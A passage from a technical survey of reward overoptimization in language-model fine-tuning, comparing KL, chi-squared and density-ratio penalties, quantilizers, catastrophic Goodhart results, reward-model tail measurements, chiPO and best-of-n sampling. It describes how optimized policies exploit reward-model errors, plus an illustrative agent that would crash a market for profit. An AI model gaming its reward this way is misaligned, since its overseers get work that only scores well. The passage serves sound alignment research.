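The other illustration is a grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. In general, for the optimal policy, the adversary's cut to an action's reward equals the action's advantage, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of the state. A strong penalty protects against large cuts but lowers the penalized score. With a weak penalty, the agent goes almost directly to the goal. The grid shows the adversary's choices, but unlike the pendulum experiment, it does not test how the policies perform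 when the training reward is wrong.

### The dispute over entropy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward entropy instead of penalizing KL. The entropy of a policy is −E_π[log π], which is largest when the policy gives every action the same probability. If there are n actions and the reference policy is uniform, KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − entropy, so the two objectives differ only by the constant λ log n and have the same best policy. Yet the robust sets that researchers derived from them had opposite properties.

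Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, started from the entropy objective. For a single decision, their condition on the reward error amounts to

Σ exp(Δ/λ) ≤ 1

with the sum over actions. An error of zero gives n on the left-hand side, so the robust set excludes the reward function used in training. In fact, if there is more than one action, the condition requires the true reward to be higher than the proxy for every action. Eysenbach and Levine state plainly that the method is not robust for its own training reward. They also found that a larger λ makes the set smaller, so adding entropy appeared to reduce robustness.

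Their own example, a choice between actions with rewards 2 and 1, shows the problem. At λ = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The worst reward function in their set gives both actions 2.31, which is more than either earned in training. With a KL penalty to a uniform reference policy, the best policy is the same, but the adversary lowers the first reward to 1.62 and raises the second to 1.62.

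Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing reference policy. Including it replaces the sum with an average, so Δ = 0 satisfies the condition and the set grows with λ. Both calculations are correct. The entropy bonus adds λ log n to the score, so the guaranteed score is higher and fewer reward functions can satisfy the guarantee. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, log n is about 11.5, so the bonus could add up to 11.5λ per token without any change in the rewards. KL therefore states the guarantee more informatively, but switching from entropy to KL with a uniform reference doesn't make any policy safer.

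Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with entropy regularization did much better than those trained without it under the worst-case reward, r − log π. The average of that reward under π is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is essentially the objective that entropy-regularized training maximizes. The result therefore confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but it is weak evidence about robustness to reward errors in practice.

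The tests of changes to the environment are more persuasive. A policy trained with entropy learned several routes for pushing a puck to a goal, and some of them still worked when the experimenters added an obstacle. In another task, a policy trained this way could still insert a peg after an adversarial search moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimeters, while the ordinary policy failed. These policies were protected because they had learned several ways to do the task. That protection does not carry over directly to a faulty reward model, which can overrate many different bad responses at once.

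### Choosing the errors first

Instead of starting with a penalty and working out which errors it covers, one can start with the errors. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that protecting against any chosen set of reward errors is equivalent to subtracting the penalty

Ω(π) = max over Δ in the set of E_π[Δ]

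This is the largest loss that an error in the set could cause. If the set contains all errors whose squares sum to at most α², the penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the policy's squared probabilities. That penalty ignores the reference policy. In the four-response example, it is α whether the policy always gives response 1 or always gives response 4, although the reward model has far more data on response 1. It would suit a developer who thought the reward model was no more reliable on common responses than on rare ones.

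Derman and colleagues can also recover the KL penalty by letting the reward of each response fall by at most λ log(π/π_ref), independently of the others. The set of allowed errors then depends on the policy, so the guarantees for two policies cover different errors. The KL set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe contains every error in Derman and colleagues' set and is the same for every policy. That makes it more useful here, because a reward model's mistakes are normally in place before fine-tuning begins.

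The approach also saves computation. On a small grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to evaluate a policy with a penalty and 54.8 seconds to evaluate it by solving the worst-case problem directly. Both methods gave the same values. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the work, names only four earlier papers that connect robustness to regularization in reinforcement learning.

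Eysenbach and Levine tried something similar while keeping the entropy bonus. They started with a list of possible reward functions and looked for a new training reward whose robust set contained all of them. In 10 problems, each with five actions and five random reward functions, the resulting policies earned on average 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing actions at random earned 60%, and optimizing the lowest reward on the list for each action earned 56%. The last method does badly because it assumes that every action could have its worst reward at the same time.

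### Any convex penalty has an adversary

The existence of an adversary is no reason to choose one penalty over another, because *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* covers every concave objective. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that, for any given policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Eysenbach and Levine give an example. If a policy π gives every action some probability, maximum-entropy training with the reward log π leads back to π.

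A penalty can be equivalent to an adversary changing the rewards and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the penalty in the four-response example is 5 times the probability of response 3, the best response. This penalty is convex, and it guarantees that the true reward is at least the penalized score if the proxy overrates response 3 by at most 5 and overrates no other response. But the proxy doesn't make that error, and the best policy under this penalty always gives response 4, which has a true reward of zero.

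Calling a regularizer "robust" is not by itself a reason to use it, as the objection says. But the robust sets are still useful, because they differ in ways that matter and one can compare them with the errors of real reward models. That comparison needs data on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and ordinary test sets contain the fewest examples of these. Because the KL limit is λ log(1/p), a developer who relies on KL assumes that overestimates grow no faster than the logarithm of a response's rarity.

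## How the tail of the reward error decides which penalty works

The KL penalty relies on overestimates growing slowly as responses get rarer. Other divergences rely on other assumptions, and the convex conjugate f* determines which. With Δ/λ as the test function, the earlier lower bound on a divergence rearranges to

E_π[Δ] ≤ λD_f(π‖π_ref) + λE_ref[f*(Δ/λ)]

Here λ can be any positive number, not just the one used in training. The left-hand side is the policy's average reward error. The bound is useless if the last average is infinite, so the faster f* grows, the rarer large errors have to be. f* grows exponentially for KL, like the square of the error for chi-squared, and only in proportion to the error for a cap on the density ratio. For total variation, f* is infinite above ½, so the error needs an upper limit.

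The table lists the assumptions from strongest to weakest. L is the density ratio of the policy to the reference policy, and Δ₊ is the overestimate, equal to Δ where Δ is positive and 0 elsewhere.

| Assumption about the error under the reference policy | What the policy must limit | Resulting bound on E_π[Δ] |
|---|---|---|
| Δ stays within a range of width B | Total variation (TV) | E_ref[Δ] + B × TV |
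| E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)] is finite for some λ | KL | λKL + λ log E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)] |
| E_ref[Δ₊^p] is finite for some p > 1 | E_ref[L^q], where 1/p + 1/q = 1 | (E_ref[Δ₊^p])^(1/p) × (E_ref[L^q])^(1/q) |
| E_ref[Δ₊] is finite | The largest density ratio, c | c × E_ref[Δ₊] |

Each step down the table assumes less about the error and restricts the policy more. If a policy never makes any response more than 10 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, its χ² is at most 9 and its KL is at most 2.3. But a policy with a KL of 2.3 can have a χ² in the millions.

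### Proofs

Moving a share of the probability changes the average error by at most that share times B, which gives the total variation bound. If the likelihood ratio L is capped at c, then E_π[Δ₊] = E_ref[LΔ₊] ≤ c E_ref[Δ₊].

The KL bound is the Donsker–Varadhan bound with Δ/λ as the test function. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the bound is λKL + σ²/(2λ), and minimizing over λ gives σ√(2KL).

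The bound with p and q is Hölder's inequality. For positive numbers u and v,

uv ≤ u^p/p + v^q/q

because the logarithm is concave: the log of the right-hand side is at least (1/p)log(u^p) + (1/q)log(v^q), which is log(uv). Now let u be Δ₊ divided by (E_ref[Δ₊^p])^(1/p), and let v be L divided by (E_ref[L^q])^(1/q). Averaged under the reference policy, the right-hand side is 1/p + 1/q = 1. So E_ref[LΔ₊], which is E_π[Δ₊], is at most the product of the two divisors.

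With p = 2, q is also 2 and the divergence is chi-squared, the subject of the next section. An error with more finite moments allows a smaller q and so a more lenient penalty. For example, q is 1.5 when p = 3 but 5 when p = 1.25. As p falls toward 1, q grows without limit and (E_ref[L^q])^(1/q) approaches the largest density ratio, so capping that ratio is the limiting case of the Hölder bounds.

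### A power-law error

Suppose that under the reference policy, the reward error exceeds x with probability x^(−a), for x ≥ 1 and some a > 1. Responses with errors above t then have a total probability of t^(−a). Another policy could multiply the probability of each of these responses by t^(a−1), which raises their total to 1/t, and reduce the probabilities of all other responses proportionally. The mean error of the responses above t is t·a/(a − 1), so they contribute a/(a − 1) to the new policy's average error, however large t is.

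The KL divergence is roughly (1/t)log(t^(a−1)), which shrinks to zero as t grows, for every a. The chi-squared divergence is roughly t^(a−2), which grows if a is above 2 and shrinks if a is below 2.

| a | t | Density ratio above t | KL | χ² | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 3.0 |

With a = 3, the change has little effect on the KL penalty. If t is a million and the policy moves 100 times as much probability, the average error rises by about 150, yet KL is only 0.003. Chi-squared works here because the error has a finite variance, 0.75. A policy with a χ² of 0.1 can raise the average error by at most √(0.1 × 0.75), or 0.27.

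With a = 1.5, the error's variance is infinite, and the chi-squared penalty fails too. The error has finite moments of order below 1.5, so a penalty on the fifth power of the density ratio would work. That fifth power averages about a million for the policy in the table. Capping the density ratio would also work. The reference policy's average error is 3, so with a cap of 10, no policy's average error can exceed 30. An exact calculation lowers that limit to 13.9.

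### Quantilizers

Among policies whose density ratio never exceeds c, the one with the highest expected proxy reward keeps the top 1/c of the reference policy's responses, ranked by proxy reward, and makes each of those c times as likely. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named such an agent a quantilizer. *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Here q equals 1/c and is unrelated to Hölder's exponent. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of maximizing instead by describing an agent that wants to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

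A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of a reference policy's actions multiplies the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm by at most 1/q. If one in 10,000 trades by human traders would set off a crash, an agent that samples from the top 1% of their trades will set one off with at most 1% of its trades. This holds even if the proxy reward ranks the disastrous trades highest. The protection depends on the reference policy being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make.

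If only the reference policy's expected cost is known, no rule does better than the quantilizer. Suppose that cost is at most C. All of it could come from a single response with reference probability p, which would then cost C/p. A policy that makes this response L times as likely has an expected cost of LC. To guarantee an expected cost of at most cC, a policy must therefore keep every density ratio at or below c, and the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward among such policies. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* attributes the result to Taylor and considers it more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

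In the four-response example, a quantilizer that samples from the top 20% gives response 3 95% of the time and response 4 5% of the time. Its true reward is 1.9, higher than that of any policy under the KL or chi-squared penalty. This is partly because the best response is common. With the top 2%, the true reward falls to 1.0, and with the top 1% it is zero because the quantilizer always gives response 4.

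A quantilizer's protection lowers performance when the proxy is good. If proxy rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, sampling from the top 1% raises the mean by 2.67. Exponential reweighting with the same KL divergence raises it by 3.03, because it gives the very best responses more weight than those just above the threshold. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% increases the quantilizer's gain only to 3.37, while the limit on its expected harm becomes ten times as high.

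A cap can also rule out good policies. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that softmax policies can have an exponentially large maximum density ratio even when the average ratio is small. If the only brilliant answer has a reference probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with a cap of 100 gives it once in 10,000 tries. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately, with a cap of 10, can make a whole sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the reference policy.

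Best-of-n sampling is a simple approximation. If a response scores higher than a share u of the reference policy's responses, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1), which is at most n. So it raises the expected value of any non-negative loss by a factor of at most n.

Whether the proxy overestimates or underestimates performance also matters. A University of Cambridge seminar notice, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), summarizes work by Ryan Carey on agents that learn from demonstrations. Quantilization has a better guarantee than other strategies if the demonstrations are adequate and the proxy overestimates performance, but if the proxy underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimization is better.

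### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that KL fails in this way for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, not only for power laws. For any mean reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that mean within that limit. To prove this, they move a probability of c/t onto rewards above t, where c is now any constant. This adds at least c to the mean in the limit. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the negative log of the tail probability at t. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this bound goes to zero as t grows.

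The argument also applies to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text. One can reweight whole responses according to their reward and then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

The mean of a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, returns to its mean under the reference policy as KL goes to zero. If the true reward has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, a policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

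These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty. They expect the true reward to end up close to its starting value if developers cap KL instead, because making rare hacks more extreme raises the proxy more for the same KL than improving ordinary responses does. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

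If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result fails under some natural ways of relaxing it. For example, suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of true reward, and every tail is light. Yet among responses with extremely high proxy rewards, the average true reward approaches zero, because large errors on mediocre responses produce such scores far more often than high true rewards do.

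Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

### Measuring the tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two older open reward models: an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

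They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They acknowledge that a stronger search might have found a worse case.

The conclusions are limited because the experiments measured the proxy reward instead of its error, and because samples of this size give little information about the far tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that the analysis neither fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for extreme values, nor checked whether its estimates were stable. In that model, an exponential tail has a shape parameter of zero, and a power law with exponent a has a shape of 1/a. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 scores, which gives the shape estimate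 a standard error of about 0.08 even if the model fits perfectly. A power law with a = 10 has a shape of 0.1, so it would be hard to tell from an exponential tail.

Later measurements mostly agree that the scores have light tails. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the scores of different responses to the same prompt are roughly normal. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 continuations of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of the scores was skewed, but the upper tail closely matched a truncated normal distribution.

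*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) comes closer to measuring the error itself. It uses six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The problems have checkable answers, so the paper can separate the scores of right and wrong responses. Right answers usually had a higher mean score, but wrong answers often had a larger variance.

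With normal tails, that difference is enough to cause overoptimization. Best-of-n first improves because right answers score higher on average, and then gets worse because the highest scores come from the group with the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the crossover comes near

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover is at about 260. This is where the highest score among wrong answers equals the highest among right ones, so accuracy may start to fall somewhat earlier or later.

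### When a light tail is not enough

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to best-of-n as n grows, assuming the true reward is bounded and independent of the error.

- With normal errors, the true reward keeps rising toward its maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the reference policy's average.

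An extreme score needs either a very large error or a somewhat smaller error plus a high true reward. Which explanation is more likely depends on the factor by which the larger error is rarer than the smaller one. For a normal distribution, this factor grows with the size of the error, so a high true reward becomes the better explanation. For a Laplace distribution, the factor is constant. If 30% of responses are right, right answers have a true reward 1 higher than wrong ones, and the Laplace scale is 1, the share of right answers among the highest scores levels off at about 54%. For a heavy tail, the factor approaches 1, and the highest scores stop carrying any information about quality.

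If reward errors are normally distributed with a variance that depends on the true reward, best-of-n converges to the level of true reward with the largest error variance. That level can be worse than a random response. In one simulation where this caused a decline, the proxy still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly, so a proxy can be accurate on average and still have a bad error tail.

They also analyzed published data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct ones than the whole set. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, for example, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Scores from the Starling family had looked light-tailed to Kwa and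 colleagues.

The results for the other 59 combinations do not prove that larger n would be safe. An error confined to the top 0.01% of scores can change the result of best-of-32 by at most 0.32% of the reward's range, but it could dominate the result at n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Its tail is technically heavy, so the true reward must eventually fall as n grows, but it was still rising at n = 512.

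*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless tries to choose the penalty for each prompt from the estimated shape of the proxy reward's upper tail. It uses the Tsallis divergence, which is (E_ref[L^q] − 1)/(q − 1) in the notation used here, and sets q according to that shape. The divergence equals χ² at q = 2 and approaches KL as q falls to 1, so changing q moves the penalty along the Hölder part of the ladder. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, across a range of models.

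Hsu and colleagues, however, use "heavy-tailed" to describe the scores rather than the error. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many responses score close to 1, which could be true even of a perfect reward model. Gui and colleagues tested whether another measure based only on scores, the spread of the top ones, predicts where limiting n would help. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used the true correctness of the top-scoring responses scored 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well. Gui and colleagues did not test Hsu and colleagues' method, but their result suggests that a developer needs some correct labels to learn much about the tail of the error.

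### What bounded rewards solve

Real rewards are bounded, so their tails are not heavy in the strict sense. A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so one of them has the highest score. Developers can also clip scores or pass them through a bounded function. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart as they define it.

But a high bound changes little in practice. In the power-law example with a = 3, if errors are clipped at 1,000, a policy can still raise the average error by about 1 with a KL divergence of 0.013. Clipping at 10 is much more effective, because a policy using the same method then needs a KL divergence of 0.37 to raise the average error by 0.84.

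Even a low bound on the reward error can leave the KL guarantee weak. If the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and KL limits the rise in average error to √(2KL). If the error averages zero under the reference policy, its average cannot rise by more than 1, so the KL bound adds no information once KL passes ½. Best-of-4 sampling already has a KL of 0.64. The rewards in the four-response example are also bounded, yet the KL policy with λ = 1 gives the overrated response almost every time.

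Gui and colleagues point out that squashing the scores without changing their order has no effect on best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order. Clipping can create ties among the highest scores, but it gives no information about which of the tied responses are good.

Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward has a heavy tail. Clipping that reward would give the agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

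## Reward models with small average squared error, and the chi-squared penalty

Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the reference policy, which keeps the average squared error on such responses small. The chi-squared divergence limits how much the error can grow when a policy shifts to other responses. Below, MSE is the average of Δ² under the reference policy.

### What training controls

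Suppose annotators score n responses from the reference policy, and developers choose whichever of K candidate reward functions has the smallest average squared distance from those scores. If the true reward is among the candidates, the MSE of the chosen function is roughly at most (log K)/n, times a factor for the noise in the scores. This is because a candidate with a much larger MSE would probably fit the sample worse than the true reward does. But a candidate that is wrong only about one response in a million can fit just as well, so the bound applies to the average error and not to the error on each response.

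Preference data determine only differences between rewards. For two independent responses from the reference policy, the average squared error in the reward difference is 2Var_ref(Δ), where Δ is the reward model's error. Training on preference data therefore controls the variance of the error but not its mean.

The size of a large reward difference is hard to learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 8 higher wins 99.97% of the time, and one whose reward is 10 higher wins 99.995%. Telling these apart takes thousands of comparisons, which is why error bounds for this model grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

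### The transfer bound

Let L be the density ratio of a policy π to the reference policy. Then

E_π[Δ] = E_ref[LΔ] ≤ √(E_ref[L²] × E_ref[Δ²]) = √((1 + χ²) × MSE)

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, the case p = 2 of Hölder's inequality, and 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient. If the MSE is 0.01, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 25 has an average overestimate of at most 0.5. For preference data, the earlier limit on how much a policy can change any average gives

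E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ] ≤ √(χ² × Var_ref(Δ))

In the four-response example, the MSE is 1. A policy that always gives response 4 has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the first bound is 10, which exactly equals the error for that policy.

KL divergence gives no comparable bound. As before, a policy that gives a one-in-a-trillion response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.22. With an MSE of 1, the proxy could overrate that response by a million, so it would overrate the policy by 10,000 on average.

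*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that no method of choosing responses can avoid the dependence on coverage. For any method and any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest possible, Huang and colleagues find a case in which the method gets at least ¼√(C × MSE) less reward than some policy with coverage at most C.

For example, suppose the proxy scores every response equally, and the reference policy's responses are divided into 100 equally likely groups. In one group the true reward is 10√MSE higher than the proxy, and nothing indicates which group it is. Any method must give at least one group a probability of 1% or less. If that is the underrated group, the method misses most of the reward the proxy underestimated, and its expected true reward is at least 9.9√MSE lower than that of a policy that always picks from that group.

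### From the bound to a penalty

Let π̂ maximize the proxy reward minus (λ/2)χ², and let π* be any policy to compare it with. The regret is the true reward of π* minus that of π̂. With σ² for the variance of the error under the reference policy,

regret ≤ σ√χ²(π*) + (λ/2)χ²(π*) + σ²/(2λ)

The first term accounts for the proxy underrating π*, and the second is the penalty on π*. The third bounds what remains of the proxy's overestimate of π̂ after subtracting the penalty on π̂. By the transfer bound, that overestimate is at most σ√χ²(π̂), and the penalty is (λ/2)χ²(π̂). Since σx is at most (λ/2)x² + σ²/(2λ) for any x, the overestimate exceeds the penalty by at most σ²/(2λ), however far π̂ is from the reference policy.

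Setting λ = σ/√χ²(π*) reduces the bound to 2σ√χ²(π*). This is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound, so if developers know only the MSE, no other penalty can do much better in the worst case. A KL penalty can't guarantee the same cancellation, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large χ².

### χPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best KL-penalized policy satisfies r = λ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The constant cancels because the likelihood depends only on differences in reward, which leaves only the policy to fit.

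In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues introduce χPO, which replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio. This replacement corresponds to a penalty of (λ/2)χ² + λKL. The method also clips the resulting reward differences.

Chi-squared alone would not allow the substitution. For a general f-divergence, the reward equals λf′(z) plus a constant only for responses to which the best policy gives positive probability. With chi-squared alone, the best policy gives zero probability to responses with low enough rewards, so the policy can't be used to work out how low those rewards were. Adding a KL term fixes this because log z falls without limit as z approaches 0, which keeps every probability positive. The KL term can have any positive weight up to λ without changing the form of the guarantee.

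The z term limits how large the density ratio can get. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the density ratio of the best χPO policy is at most 1 + R/λ, while under KL alone it can approach exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. The 1 + R/λ bound follows from the link function, z + log z. Some response has a ratio of 1 or less, so its link value is at most 1, and no other response's link value can be more than R/λ higher.

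For K candidate policies and n comparisons, the main theorem bounds the regret, with probability 1 − δ, by a constant times

Ve^(2R) × √(C log(K/δ)/n)

C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and V bounds the range of the rewards that the candidate policies imply. Halving the regret takes four times as much data. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is about 7 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the coverage of the worst-covered candidate policy, even if the comparison policy is well covered.

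### The four-action example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four actions, where n is again the number of comparisons.

| Action | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner is told that one of the two rare actions earns 1 and the other 0, but not which. With a probability of about 14%, neither appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. It can't reliably find the good action in this case, but it should at least be able to match the baseline, which has a coverage coefficient of 2.

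Here is how far each policy's true reward falls below the baseline when n = 1,000 and the learner has picked wrongly:

| λ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.149 |

For any λ up to 1/(2 log n), or 0.072 here, DPO chooses the bad action at least about half the time, while χPO with λ = 0.05 chooses it 0.5% of the time. But DPO does work in this example with a larger λ. At λ = 1/log n, or 0.145, its regret is only about 1/√n. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO fails for every λ.

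A second, equally common prompt shows why a large λ fails in general. This prompt has two responses, each with reference probability ½, and the fitted reward correctly rates one of them higher by 1/(2 log n). If λ is large enough to protect DPO on the first prompt, DPO gives the worse response on the second at least 27% of the time. The resulting loss shrinks only like 1/log n. With a million comparisons, DPO's average regret over the two prompts is about 0.007 at the best single λ, while χPO's is about 0.00006 at λ = 0.001.

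### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
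| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO in the standard setup (first row) is smaller than the standard errors. χPO does better when training is long or the penalty is weak. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger total penalty, because at the same λ χPO applies the whole KL penalty and adds chi-squared to it. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each method over a wide range. Still, the table shows that a developer who sets λ ten times too low would lose a few points with χPO and nearly everything with DPO.

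### InferenceTimePessimism and best-of-n

Developers can also apply the chi-squared penalty without any training, by choosing among samples from the reference policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces a method for this, InferenceTimePessimism. Its target is the best chi-squared policy, whose density ratio is

relu((r − τ)/λ)

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and τ is the threshold that makes the ratios average 1. The method estimates τ from a batch of samples. It then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its ratio, so that a response with the highest possible reward is always accepted. This is rejection sampling. It needs a number of samples roughly proportional to R/λ, whereas sampling from the KL policy in the same way can take exp(R/λ).

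In the four-response example with λ = 1, τ is −0.22. The acceptance probabilities for responses 1 to 4 are 2%, 12%, 22% and 100%, and the method needs about 10 draws on average. It returns response 4 about 10% of the time. A larger sample budget only improves the approximation to a fixed policy, so it makes that figure more exact but does not raise it.

In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of search and the strength of the regularization. In the example, the true reward is 1.70 at n = 11 but only 0.73 at n = 100, because response 4 appears among 100 samples 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears. By n = 1,000, the true reward is almost zero.

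The transfer bound explains the decline. The density ratio of best-of-n is at most n, so its coverage coefficient is also at most n, and the average overestimate is at most √(n × MSE). Increasing n raises this bound but lowers the risk of drawing too few good responses, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly C/n. The best n balances the two and gives a regret of about (C × MSE)^(1/3), compared with √(C × MSE) for InferenceTimePessimism. If C is near 1 and the MSE is one in a million, these regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n gives best-of-n a better rate in general. InferenceTimePessimism needs more samples, on the order of 1/√MSE, which is about 1,000 in this example, compared with about 100 for best-of-n.

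Best-of-n closes the gap when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is close to its average ratio. This is the case for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a share p of the reference policy's answers is right, the policy that gives only right answers makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely.

The experiments used tasks of this type: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for InferenceTimePessimism (before the slash) and best-of-8,192 (after it).

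| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but the margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other tasks, so few of the differences are clear. The clearest is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n's answers were worse than the base model's. Huang and colleagues tuned λ but kept n at 8,192, which put best-of-n at a disadvantage.

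### When only rankings matter

The strongest challenge to chi-squared comes from *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the chi-squared method in practice, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They think the theory in the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, measured the wrong things.

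They replace the true reward with the win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats one from the reference policy. They also replace the MSE with the share of pairs of reference responses that the proxy ranks wrongly, counting a mistaken tie as half an error. Multiplying both the proxy and true rewards by 10 multiplies the MSE by 100 but doesn't change any ranking.

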